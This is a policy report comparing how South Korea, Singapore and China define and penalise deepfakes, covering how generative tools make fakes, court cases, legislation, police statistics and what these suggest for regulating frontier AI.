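# How South Korea, Singapore and China regulate deepfakes, and what their experience suggests for governing frontier AI

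## Deepfakes, frontier AI and two ways of writing rules for them

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. It is one kind of synthetic media, which covers images, video, audio and text that software has made or altered, now mostly with artificial intelligence (AI). Deepfakes are used in satire, fraud and election campaigns, but most are sexual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and the targets are overwhelmingly women and girls.

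South Korea, Singapore and China regulate deepfakes differently. South Korea punishes people who make, share, keep or watch sexual deepfakes. Singapore bans fake videos of election candidates and can order platforms to remove harmful content. China requires AI services to register with the state, pass a security review and label what they generate. Meanwhile, governments are deciding how to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose possible harms go well beyond deepfakes. Deepfake law is a good place to look for lessons because it is one of the few areas of AI law with several years of enforcement behind it.

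### How software turns a photograph into a fake

A generative model is a program that has learned patterns from a large collection of examples and can produce new examples of the same kind. It stores those patterns in its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts.

The face-swap programs that spread on Reddit in late 2017 needed many pictures of two people. One neural network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers for pose, expression and lighting. Two more networks, one per person, learned to rebuild that person's face from such a list. The user then fed in video of the first person and rebuilt every frame with the second person's network, so the second person's face appeared with the first person's movements. This took skill, and because it also took many photographs, celebrities were the easiest targets.

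Diffusion models removed most of that work. In training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts a little at a time, guided at each step by a prompt. A "nudifying" program applies a similar process to the clothed part of an ordinary photograph and leaves the face and background unchanged. It invents the body from patterns in pictures of other people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that one early app, DeepNude, could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. Newer video models can turn a single photograph into a short clip.

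Users can also teach a model one particular face. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a layer with a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights, the add-on can be two smaller grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which are multiplied together to adjust the whole layer. This means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and the resulting file is easy to share. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

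Voice cloning works similarly. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a paper on defences against cloning, describes the process. Software converts a recording of the target into a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds, whatever the words. It then combines that list with typed text to work out the sounds, and a vocoder turns the result into audio. Current models need only seconds of speech and no retraining for a new speaker, according to *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a paper on improving speech recognition for people with impaired speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. Listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time.

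Using these models stopped requiring any skill once companies built them into commercial nudifying sites, where a user uploads one photograph and clicks a button. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request such images, and identified 24,105 sexual fakes. Ordinary people made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that increase probably reflects the choice of site, since MrDeepFakes, the marketplace at the centre of earlier work, allowed only celebrity targets. Still, requests for non-celebrities on 4chan outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

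### Frontier models and open weights

Frontier models cost far more to build than a nudifying app and can do many more things. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the same system can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. The risks they review include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

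Deepfakes and frontier AI overlap, because a large company's general-purpose system can also generate deepfakes. In December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

Deepfakes and frontier AI also both involve open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Developers cannot recall these models after release, users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Open models already dominate the sexual deepfake trade that Cui and colleagues measured, with the Stable Diffusion family producing over 40% of the images and a model called Wan about two-thirds of the videos. This trade is a current example, at lower stakes, of how law copes with dangerous models that cannot be recalled.

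### The chain from developer to viewer

Several parties help make and spread a deepfake. A developer trains the model, and an app maker offers it through a website or chat window. A user types the prompt and uploads the result, a platform carries it, and viewers watch it, save it or pass it on. Ding and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown of 11 kinds of technology, which also includes training datasets, search engines, app stores and payment processors.

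Lawmakers can place a duty at any of these links. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant was behind the scheme. A magician made the audio for $150 with a service that cost as little as $5 a month, and a telephone company transmitted the calls. The consultant was fined $6 million and the telephone company $1 million. Other lawmakers might have held the cloning service responsible for letting a stranger copy a president's voice.

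South Korea places most of the responsibility on individuals, including viewers. Singapore relies on platforms, though its authorities can also give orders to individuals. China makes parties at every layer liable, from model developers through app stores to users, as *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* sets out.

Action against one part of the deepfake supply chain tends to move the activity elsewhere. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepFakes. Ding and colleagues see the same pattern with apps and models, which are soon replaced when regulators or companies take them down. They also found that several US state laws punish the "creation" of intimate fakes without making clear who in the supply chain counts as a creator. Some evidence suggests that targeting producers could still work. The 4chan trade depended on a small core of active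 producers, the busiest of whom made 780 items, so police might seriously disrupt it by identifying a few dozen people, though this is difficult on an anonymous forum.

### Rules about content and rules about capability

South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes is a content-focused rule, meaning that it applies because of what a piece of media shows or how someone uses it. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors charged a man with sharing AI-generated nude images in a chat room. His lawyer argued that the women did not exist. The court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish a real victim, and the power of the software did not affect the verdict.

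A capability-focused rule applies to a model based on what it can do, or on a proxy for it. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and are subject to extra duties. The threshold applies whether or not anyone has yet used the model to cause harm.

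Models used to make deepfakes can easily fall below such a threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (roughly, a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 30 billion weights would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated deepfake, voice-cloning and disinformation campaigns with models below that size. He estimated that ten older data-centre chips, worth thousands of dollars second-hand, could run the most demanding campaign. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for every such campaign. He thinks lowering the threshold would not help much, because the ordinary business and research workloads he measured needed more computing power than the attacks did.

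Each kind of rule has a gap. Content rules usually apply only once harmful content exists, while compute thresholds exclude small models that already hurt people. Some rules fit neither description well. In China, a company must register its algorithm or AI service with the authorities (a "filing") before launching a public service, whatever that service later produces.

### Three legal systems

*Problem of combating fake news in a globalized world* (Min, 2026) ranks South Korea's measures against false information among the most stringent in any democracy and notes that its defamation law can punish even some true statements. Police and prosecutors pursue offenders, and the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) reviews online content and seeks its removal or blocking. *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (The Korea Herald, 2026) describes the KCSC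 as state-run. Political deadlock halted its work for several months in 2024, according to *The paradox of digital safety* (Monash Lens). A separate communications regulator relaunched in October 2025 as the Korea Media Communications Commission (MLex, *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission*, 2025).

Korean deepfake law has tended to follow public anger. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* traces the 2020 offence to mass protests over spy-camera footage, and the 2024 revision to a journalist's discovery that August of dozens of Telegram chat groups where men traded fakes of women they knew. In November 2024, 272 of the 273 lawmakers present voted to allow undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against adults, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital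 sex crimes targeting adults* (2024).

Singapore holds regular elections, but the same party has governed since before independence, and the constitution lets Parliament restrict speech on broad grounds. The country typically regulates through directions, which are legally binding orders from an authority to a person or platform. *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* (Koh, 2026) describes who can issue them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority directs social media platforms over the worst content, such as child sexual exploitation and terrorism. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the government can direct any online service or individual when it reasonably suspects a link to listed offences. The Online Safety Commission (OSC), open since 29 June 2026, acts on reports from victims. It began with harassment, stalking and intimate image abuse, and will cover deepfake abuse as a separate category later.

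China is a one-party state in which government agencies both write and enforce binding rules for the internet. The lead agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), usually issues AI rules jointly with other bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a rough division of labour in which the CAC runs campaigns against companies and platforms, while the public security ministry pursues users who spread AI-made falsehoods. How the two refer cases to each other remains unclear. Chinese rules cover "deep synthesis", meaning technologies that generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so they apply to far more than deepfakes.

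| Date | State | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Singapore | Penal Code changes criminalise making, sharing, keeping or accessing voyeuristic recordings and intimate images |
| January 2020 | China | Audio-video rules require a prominent label on non-authentic content made with deep learning |
| 2020 | South Korea | First offence aimed at sexual deepfakes |
| March 2022 | China | Rules on recommendation algorithms give platforms a duty to label synthetic content |
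| 2022 | Singapore | Broadcasting Act changes allow orders to social media platforms |
| January 2023 | China | Deep synthesis rules cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| 2023 | Singapore | Online Criminal Harms Act |
| August 2023 | China | Interim rules on generative AI services take effect |
| September 2024 | South Korea | National Assembly extends the offence to keeping and watching |
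| October 2024 | Singapore | Parliament bans fake videos of election candidates |
| September 2025 | China | Labelling Measures take effect |
| November 2025 | Singapore | Parliament passes the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, the basis for the OSC |
| January 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act, a general AI law, takes effect |
| July 2026 | South Korea | Revised network law on false information takes effect |

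The last entry, which Jung (2026) explains in *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*, covers more than deepfakes. The opposition People Power Party protested against it in black masks.

### Template or warning

A deepfake law can serve as a template for frontier AI only if some facts about deepfakes also hold for frontier models. One is that an official can see the harm in the output. A sexual deepfake is itself the injury, and a judge can rule on it by looking at it. But if a model finds a flaw in a hospital's network for an attacker, the output is a few lines of code much like what a security engineer would want, and the injury happens elsewhere.

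Waiting also makes sense only if late action still does some good. Taking a video down after a day doesn't undo the harm to the victim but does limit the spread, whereas no authority can order the removal of a pathogen. Policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". With deepfakes, legislators mostly waited. South Korea created its first deepfake offence more than two years after the Reddit face swaps, and made its major revision only after the Telegram groups surfaced. That pace may be far too slow for frontier AI, depending on how fast and how severe one expects the harm to be.

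The duty must also fall on someone the government can reach. That includes a platform with an office in Singapore or a company that wants Chinese customers, but mostly not an anonymous person running an open-weight model at home. For another country to adopt the law, it must also be compatible with that country's legal system. In GZERO Media's *South Korea banned deepfakes. Is that a realistic solution for the US?*, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called a Korean-style ban "a complete nonstarter" under the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee. Duties that apply to a product before launch may be easier for other countries to adopt than bans on content, but they have their own problems in countries that distrust licensing.

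The same laws would be a warning if abuse kept growing despite higher penalties, if users routinely removed the labels, if removal orders reached only the large platforms that cooperate anyway, or if security reviews tested mainly for political acceptability and let dangerous capabilities through.

The remaining questions about each tool are whether it has reduced the harm it was meant to reduce, and whether whatever made it work also exists for frontier models. A tool that works on deepfakes may not work on frontier AI. For example, the threat of prison may well deter people from watching deepfakes, but this approach can't carry over to cyberattacks because they have no viewers.

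## What the laws count as illegal or regulated media

South Korea's main deepfake offence applies only to sexual fakes of real people, and Singapore's election law applies only to realistic fakes of candidates. China's deep synthesis provisions apply to almost anything generative software produces, whether or not it shows a person. These definitions determine which harms each law can address and how well it works when the technology changes.

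### South Korea: a real person in a sexual fake

Article 14-2 of the *Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes* defines the Korean offence. According to a lawyer quoted by Hao (郝, 2026) in *用AI伪造色情影像1141份，在韩留学中国博士生获刑1年半*, a person commits it by editing, combining or processing someone else's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that may arouse sexual desire or shame. The maker need not have shown the result to anyone.

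Before this offence took effect in June 2020, prosecutors could bring only defamation or obscenity charges, both of which had strict requirements, according to Cho and Song's *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns*.

Article 14-2 also covers images made without AI. One defendant made a minor's photograph sexual by placing something in front of it and photographing the two together. An appeal court convicted him of editing false images, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) let the conviction stand. Realism is not an element of the offence either, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone believed the image was real.

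The sexual element is less clear-cut. Park (박, 2026), in *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에…50대 구청 공무원 벌금형*, reports that a Seoul district official took a colleague's picture from the staff directory, used generative AI to make the two look like a couple, and posted the results on his social media profile. In September 2026, the judge rejected his argument that such pictures could not cause sexual shame. She held that the element is not confined to nudity and can cover clothes tight enough to show the outline of the body. She fined him 5 million won for the fakes and another 1 million for defamation.

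The Ministry of Justice (법무부, 2026) is discussing reforms with victims' groups and other ministries, including deleting the phrase "sexual desire or shame". Unless the replacement wording keeps a sexual element, the offence could cover every unwanted edit of a face.

### Singapore: a candidate in a realistic fake

Singapore's ban covers "digitally generated or manipulated" online election advertising that "realistically depicts a candidate" saying or doing something the candidate never said or did. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) used this wording when it presented the bill in *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024).

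"Advertising" here includes any online material that a reasonable person could see as helping a party or candidate to win, improving their standing with voters, or damaging their rivals, so an ordinary unpaid post can qualify. Almost any method of manipulation counts, including non-AI techniques, for which MDDI gives Photoshop, dubbing and splicing as examples.

The other conditions are much narrower. The ban does not cover cartoons of candidates, beauty filters, lighting adjustments or entertainment that does not realistically depict a candidate, according to ministry examples reported by Mothership, a Singapore news site. It does cover realistic fakes, whether they are flattering or hostile to the candidate. The ban protects only people whose names the Elections Department has published as prospective or actual candidates, and only during the election period.

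The ban is limited to candidates partly because somebody has to know whether the video is false. Singapore's general law on online falsehoods, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), works when the government knows the facts, for example about housing prices. Officials often can't know what a politician did or didn't say. The ministry told Mothership that it therefore needs the candidate to say that the content is a misrepresentation.

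### China: a family of algorithms

Article 23 of China's provisions defines deep synthesis as technology that uses "deep learning, virtual reality, and other generative synthesis algorithms" to produce online information. That is the translation by Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy. The article then gives six groups of examples:

- text, such as articles, changes of style, and question-and-answer dialogue
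- speech, such as text-to-speech and voice conversion
- other audio, such as music and background sound
- faces and other biometric features in images and video
- other image work, such as generation, enhancement and restoration
- digital humans and virtual scenes

The definition of deep synthesis covers media even when there is no victim and no one is deceived. Using an online service to restore a torn family photograph counts, and so does generating background music for a holiday video.

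Unlike the other two definitions, the Chinese one determines only when a service provider has duties, such as labelling. When media meets the Korean definition, someone has probably committed a crime. The Chinese prohibitions are in Article 6, which bans using these services to produce content that is already illegal, to spread false news, or to "harm national image", among other things.

### Five hard cases

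The table applies each definition to the same five cases. It covers only the three laws above, and other laws in each country may still apply.

| Case | South Korea: Article 14-2 | Singapore: election ban | China: deep synthesis provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nude of an adult who does not exist | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Obvious AI satire of a politician | Outside unless sexual | Outside | Inside |
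| Crude edit made without AI | Inside if sexual | Inside if realistic and of a candidate | Outside |
| Realistic, non-sexual AI fake of a non-candidate | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| AI-written text | Outside | Probably outside | Inside |

Singapore handles satire best of the three, at least when it is obviously a joke. A puppet version of a candidate is safe because it is not realistic. A deadpan parody that looks like real footage is riskier, since the ministry's test concerns how the candidate appears and has no stated exception for humour. In South Korea, a sexual caricature made from a politician's photograph could meet every element of Article 14-2, even if nobody believed it was real. China regulates satire if it was made with software, and an official could decide that a joke about a national leader harms the national image.

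The definition that is broadest in other respects does not cover crude edits made without a generative algorithm, such as a face cut and pasted by hand or a recording slowed down to make the speaker sound drunk. Such edits may mislead people as well as a deepfake would. Singapore's law can cover them because it includes non-AI methods, though some edits are too clumsy to be realistic.

Poor quality can also matter in South Korea when the charge is possession of child sexual exploitation material, which falls under a different statute. In June 2026 a court in Cheonan acquitted a man of that charge after he had paid 20,000 won (about $13) for composites of underage celebrities' faces on other women's nude bodies, Herald Business reports. *10대 아이돌 알몸 합성사진 구매한 20대... "완성도 떨어져" 무죄* (Ji [지], 2026) attributes the acquittal to the low quality of the composites. The Supreme Court had held in August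 2025 that a composite shows an image of a child, and that no actual child "appears" in it. A composite can still be illegal if it is clearly recognisable as depicting a minor, and judges must weigh the figure's apparent age and physical development, the real person's identity, the source of the image and the scene it shows. These factors give the defence more to argue about than Article 14-2 does.

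The main weakness of the election ban is that it covers only fakes of candidates. A realistic fake video of a retired prime minister endorsing an opposition party two days before the vote might sway more voters than a fake of an obscure candidate. To act against it, the government would have to rely on POFMA, where it would face the difficulty the ministry described in knowing the facts.

China's rules explicitly cover text, which comes first in their list. South Korea's Article 14-2 covers only material that uses a person's face, body or voice, so it does not cover a written sexual story about a real colleague. Singapore's law applies to content that "realistically depicts" a candidate, which a typed false quotation probably does not do, and Mothership's specific examples involve sound, images or video. A fabricated quotation can do as much damage as a fabricated clip, but newspapers and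 voters have had much longer to get used to fabricated quotations.

### The Goyang acquittal

A Korean court has already heard a case about nude images of people who may not exist. Jung recounts the case, which involved a Telegram chat room, from a 2025 report in the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. Prosecutors charged a man with distributing sexual deepfakes, and he was tried in Goyang, a city in Gyeonggi Province. His lawyer said that AI had invented the women, and the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish whether any of them was real.

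The court found only that the prosecution had not proved the women were real, which is enough for an acquittal. This widens the gap, because a defendant can make the same argument when someone runs a real woman's photograph through a nudifying program and the police can't identify her. Images in anonymous chat rooms often come without names, and a good generated face looks like a photograph, so the image alone may not show whether the woman is real.

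Korean judges have little room to close this gap. In September 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원, 2025) repeated that courts may not stretch the words of a criminal statute against a defendant. The court had read the same act literally in an earlier ruling (대법원, 2024), holding that the neighbouring Article 14, which punishes the secret filming of "a person's body", does not cover filming an image of a body. Article 14-2 requires a person's face, body or voice and an act against that person's will, and an invented woman has no will.

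By contrast, Korean law already punishes sexual material that shows invented minors. Park (박, 2026) reports in *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌"* that the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld those provisions on 24 June 2026. The two challengers had faced charges over sexual comics with underage characters. The court did not accept that drawings are clearly less dangerous than real material, because simplified and symbolic images can make a stronger impression. It also noted that AI lets anyone produce such images with a simple prompt. It rejected the arguments based on free expression and vagueness.

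### The bill on fictional people

Huh Young, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, and nine colleagues want to extend the sexual crimes act to fictional adults. According to Jung, their bill would cover anyone who uses AI or similar technology to make sexually explicit material showing an invented person who "could be mistaken for a real individual". Making or distributing it would carry up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won ($36,000). Possessing, buying, storing or watching it would carry up to three years or 30 million won. In August 2026 the bill was before a subcommittee of the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee.

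The best argument for the bill is that prosecutors would no longer have to identify the woman in the picture. They would only have to show that a viewer could think she was real. The defence that worked in Goyang would fail, including in cases where a real victim exists but nobody has identified her.

The argument against the bill starts with the existing offence, Article 14-2, which punishes people for using someone's face, body or voice against that person's will. If the person depicted doesn't exist, it is unclear whose interest the law protects, particularly when the maker never shares the image. Under the bill, an adult who made such an image and kept it private could go to prison for as long as someone who made fakes of his colleagues.

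There is some Korean precedent for leaving such conduct alone. Cho and Song describe a June 2019 Supreme Court ruling that allowed imports of "real dolls", sex dolls modelled on the human body, on grounds of individual freedom. A doll that resembles nobody in particular also has no identifiable victim. The comparison is limited, since a doll can't spread through a chat room or pass for a photograph of a real woman. Cho and Song draw the opposite lesson and call for tighter rules on dolls, because a buyer could order one with a real person's face.

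Supporters of the bill can cite the Constitutional Court's decision on comics, but much of its reasoning is about children. The court argued that the material distorts viewers' attitudes to sex and can lead to sexual crimes against minors. Supporters would have to argue separately that pictures of fictional adults lead to crimes against real adults. Alongside the bill, Jung cites an increase in reported deepfake sex crimes from 31 in 2020 to 550 in 2024. The increase doesn't establish that link, because the totals don't show how many of the crimes, if any, involved invented people.

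The boundary would also be hard to draw. A photorealistic character in an adult game could be mistaken for a real person, and so could a digital actor in a film's sex scene. Whether such a work was criminal might depend on how realistic the artist made the character look. An obscenity charge needs no identifiable victim, so prosecutors can presumably already act against people who share this material. The bill would then mainly add heavier penalties and the power to punish people for making, keeping or watching it in private.

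A bill limited to distribution, with lower penalties than for fakes of real people, would deal with most of the Goyang problem while restricting private expression much less. It would still apply to some people who share images that depict no real person, but they would at least have circulated a realistic sexual image that others may attach a real woman's name to.

### Why Chinese law already covered chatbots

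China issued its provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, chatbots were the best-known AI products in the world, and a Chinese company that wanted to offer one to the public already had to follow binding rules.

This was partly lucky timing, but it was possible because the drafters started from what generative software could do. Language models that could write articles and answer questions existed well before ChatGPT, although few members of the public used them, so the drafters listed "question-answer dialogue" along with face replacement. Under Article 17, services that simulate a natural person in dialogue or writing must also carry a prominent label where they might confuse the public. A legislature that started from the harm deepfakes had caused by 2022 would have had little reason to mention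 chatbots. South Korea's 2020 offence, for example, covers a chatbot's output only if it includes a sexual fake of a real person.

This foresight makes the definition very broad. It puts music generators and photo restorers in the same category as voice cloning, so the provisions have to separate risky services from harmless ones duty by duty. For example, the phrase "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" determines who must register an algorithm with the authorities. It is much harder for a company to tell whether its product can mobilise society than whether it uses deep learning, and the authority that interprets the phrase also enforces it. The Chinese rules rely on several such vague expressions, while critics of Huh's bill worry about one in a criminal statute.

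China's deep synthesis provisions covered chatbots but did not regulate them adequately, since many of the duties were aimed at fake faces and voices. In August 2023, only seven months after the provisions took effect, China brought in separate measures for generative AI services.

For frontier AI, the Chinese definition has the advantage of being broader than the other two. If a general-purpose model writes working malware, the Korean and Singaporean definitions don't apply, because the output neither depicts a real person nor misrepresents a candidate. The Chinese definition plausibly does, because code is text. But it applies equally to a model that can write only harmless text, so it doesn't help a regulator identify dangerous models. It also describes software that produces information, which fits a chatbot better than an AI agent that moves money or operates machinery. And because the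 provisions govern internet services, they largely exclude a person who runs an open-weight model privately, however capable the model is.

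## Criminal penalties for making, sharing, keeping and watching deepfakes

South Korea relies more heavily on criminal punishment than Singapore or China. Since October 2024, a person there can go to prison for making, sharing, keeping or just watching a sexual deepfake of a real adult. Police now solve most of the cases they record. But judges still suspend many sentences, most deepfake suspects are teenagers, and the number of fakes reaching the content regulator is on course for a record in 2026.

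### The 2020 offence and its gaps

The National Assembly created the offence, Article 14-2 of the sexual crimes act, in March 2020, during the uproar over the "Nth room" case. Men running chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram had blackmailed women and girls into filming sexual acts and charged other users to watch. Human Rights Now (2026), a Japanese group that interviewed Korean police and regulators, cites 1,154 victims and about 260,000 users. The footage was real, but lawmakers tightened the law on digital sex crimes generally, including fakes.

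The original offence carried up to five years in prison, and prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the fake. A man who made fakes of a colleague and kept them on his laptop could say they were only for him. Han Min-kyung studied 124 first-instance judgments and found that judges read the intent requirement strictly and that it often decided whether they convicted. Baek and Park (2025) summarise her study in a report for the Gyeonggi Women and Family Foundation, a provincial research institute.

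The 2020 law also did not make it a crime to watch deepfakes. *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*, by Jo and Jang, described a man who put his former girlfriend's face on another woman's body and posted the videos on Instagram. Police arrested him, but the people who watched the videos had committed no crime, because only the law on child sexual exploitation material covered viewing.

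### The 2024 amendments

In August 2024, as the Telegram groups came to light, unconfirmed lists of schools with deepfake victims spread online. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* describes girls and women rushing to remove photographs from their social media accounts. By 6 September the Education Ministry had counted 617 victims at schools, 588 of them students. The Assembly amended the act that month, and the changes took effect on 16 October.

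| Conduct | Before October 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake | Up to 5 years, if the maker intended to distribute it | Up to 7 years or a fine of up to 50 million won, whatever the maker intended |
| Sharing it | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Sharing it online for profit | No minimum | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or watching it | No offence if the victim was an adult | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |
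| Threatening someone with it | No specific offence | At least 1 year |
| Using the threat to force someone to do something | No specific offence | At least 3 years |

Sentences for people who habitually make or share deepfakes can be increased by up to half, which raises the seven-year maximum to ten and a half years. Sharing a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted is a crime even if that person agreed to have it made.

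Press summaries of the amendments match the statute on the main points but differ on some details. Daum's *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* leaves out watching, which the statute includes. The Star gave three and five years as the maximum terms for blackmailing and coercing a minor with such material, but these are the minimums.

The ban on possession and viewing does not contain the word "knowingly", but Korean criminal law requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. Someone who opens a link without knowing what it contains should therefore have a defence. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* probably goes too far in comparing the ban to strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without knowing the relevant facts.

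Penalties are much higher when the material counts as child sexual exploitation material, which can include fakes of anyone under 19. Making it carries five years to life in prison, distributing it carries at least three years, and buying, possessing or watching it carries at least one. On paper, a student who fakes a nude of a classmate therefore risks a longer sentence than an adult who fakes one of a colleague.

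The invented women in the Goyang acquittal are one gap in Article 14-2, but there are others. The offence is editing a photograph, video or recording of someone. Baek and Park warn that the law does not cover pictures generated from a typed prompt by a model that has learned a person's face, since there is no original to edit. Prosecutors could argue that training a model on photographs is a way of processing them, but courts might not read a criminal statute that broadly. Baek and Park also describe posts that place a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details beside a stranger's sex video, so that viewers think she is the woman in it. Article 14-2 does not apply to these posts because nobody has combined the two images into one, although the harm to her may be just as bad.

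The Assembly also gave police wider undercover powers. Since September 2021, officers investigating online sexual crimes against children have been able to conceal that they are police and, with a court's permission, adopt a false identity, including false documents and contracts. According to Human Rights Now, police ran 699 undercover operations up to June 2025 and caught 1,980 people, though only 171 operations used a false identity. Since June 2025, police have also been able to use these powers in cases with adult victims.

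### Reconciling the police figures

Between November 2024 and October 2025, police recorded 1,827 deepfake sex offences, solved 1,462 of them and arrested 1,438 people, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). "Arrested" here means that police identified and booked a suspect. They held only 72 of these people in custody.

*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung Min-ho, 2026) reports a lower figure, 1,553, which was given at an Amnesty International forum in Seoul in August 2026. It covers the same 12 months as the 1,827, so it does not show a decline. It counts only false-video offences under the sexual crimes act, while the 1,827 also includes 274 cases of child sexual exploitation material made with deepfake or similar tools. The Korea Herald reported that police counted deepfakes of minors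 in both categories. However, the four categories in the announcement add up to exactly 4,413, the total number of reported digital sex crimes, so the total probably contains no double counting.

The figures for 2024 are harder to reconcile. The 550 cases that the press often cites come from the police's annual crime statistics. Human Rights Now gives 1,202 cases for 2024, and Baek and Park list 964 reports to police by 25 October of that year. The annual statistics may be lower because some reports turned out to involve a different offence, or because police add cases to them only at a later stage. In 2021, however, the annual statistics included 259 offences, more than the 156 reports.

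| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 2024 | False-video offences in the annual crime statistics |
| 964 | 1 January to 25 October 2024 | Reports to police |
| 1,202 | 2024 | Deepfake sex crimes known to police |
| 910 | January to June 2025 | Deepfake sex crimes known to police |
| 1,553 | November 2024 to October 2025 | False-video offences under the sexual crimes act |
| 1,827 | November 2024 to October 2025 | The same, plus child sexual exploitation material made with deepfake tools |

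The 1,827 cases recorded over the full crackdown year are therefore better compared with the 1,202 than with the 550, which would wrongly suggest that offences more than tripled. Both the 1,827 and the 910 cases in the first half of 2025 work out at about five a day, which suggests that they use the same definition. If the 1,202 does too, recorded cases rose by about half. This is approximate because the periods for the 1,202 and the 1,827 overlap by two months.

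The share of cases that police solve has changed more clearly. Human Rights Now puts it at 51.6% in 2023, 44.1% in 2024 and 78.9% in the first half of 2025. For the whole crackdown year it was 80%. The group attributes the improvement partly to Telegram, which began giving police information in October 2024, after they opened a preliminary inquiry into whether it was abetting the crimes. Investigators also have software that classifies a video as real or fake, usually within ten minutes. Police claim it is 99% accurate, but they can't use its results as evidence in court, so they mainly use it to decide what to investigate.

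### Teenage suspects

Jung Min-ho reports that police arrested 3,557 people for all digital sex crimes, and that 1,761 of them, "or 47.6 percent", were teenagers. But 1,761 is 49.5% of 3,557. The error is probably in the headcount, because Financial News, which covered the police announcement the day it was made, also gives 47.6%, without a headcount, and its percentages for the five age groups add up to 100. If so, about 1,693 of those arrested were teenagers.

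The claim that over 90% of suspects are in their teens or twenties is true only of deepfake cases. The Korea Herald reports that teenagers make up 61.8% of deepfake suspects, or 895 people, and those in their twenties make up 30.2%, for a total of 92%. (61.8% of 1,438 suspects is about 889, so one of these numbers is slightly off.) The two age groups make up 80.8% of suspects in all digital sex crimes.

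Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects has fallen since the first ten months of 2024, when police caught 411 teenagers among 506 suspects (81.2%). The number of teenage suspects more than doubled by the following year, but the number of adult suspects grew faster, from 95 to more than 500. This may be partly because the 2024 amendments made it a crime to buy, keep or watch deepfakes. Better information from Telegram may also have helped police identify adults they previously could not.

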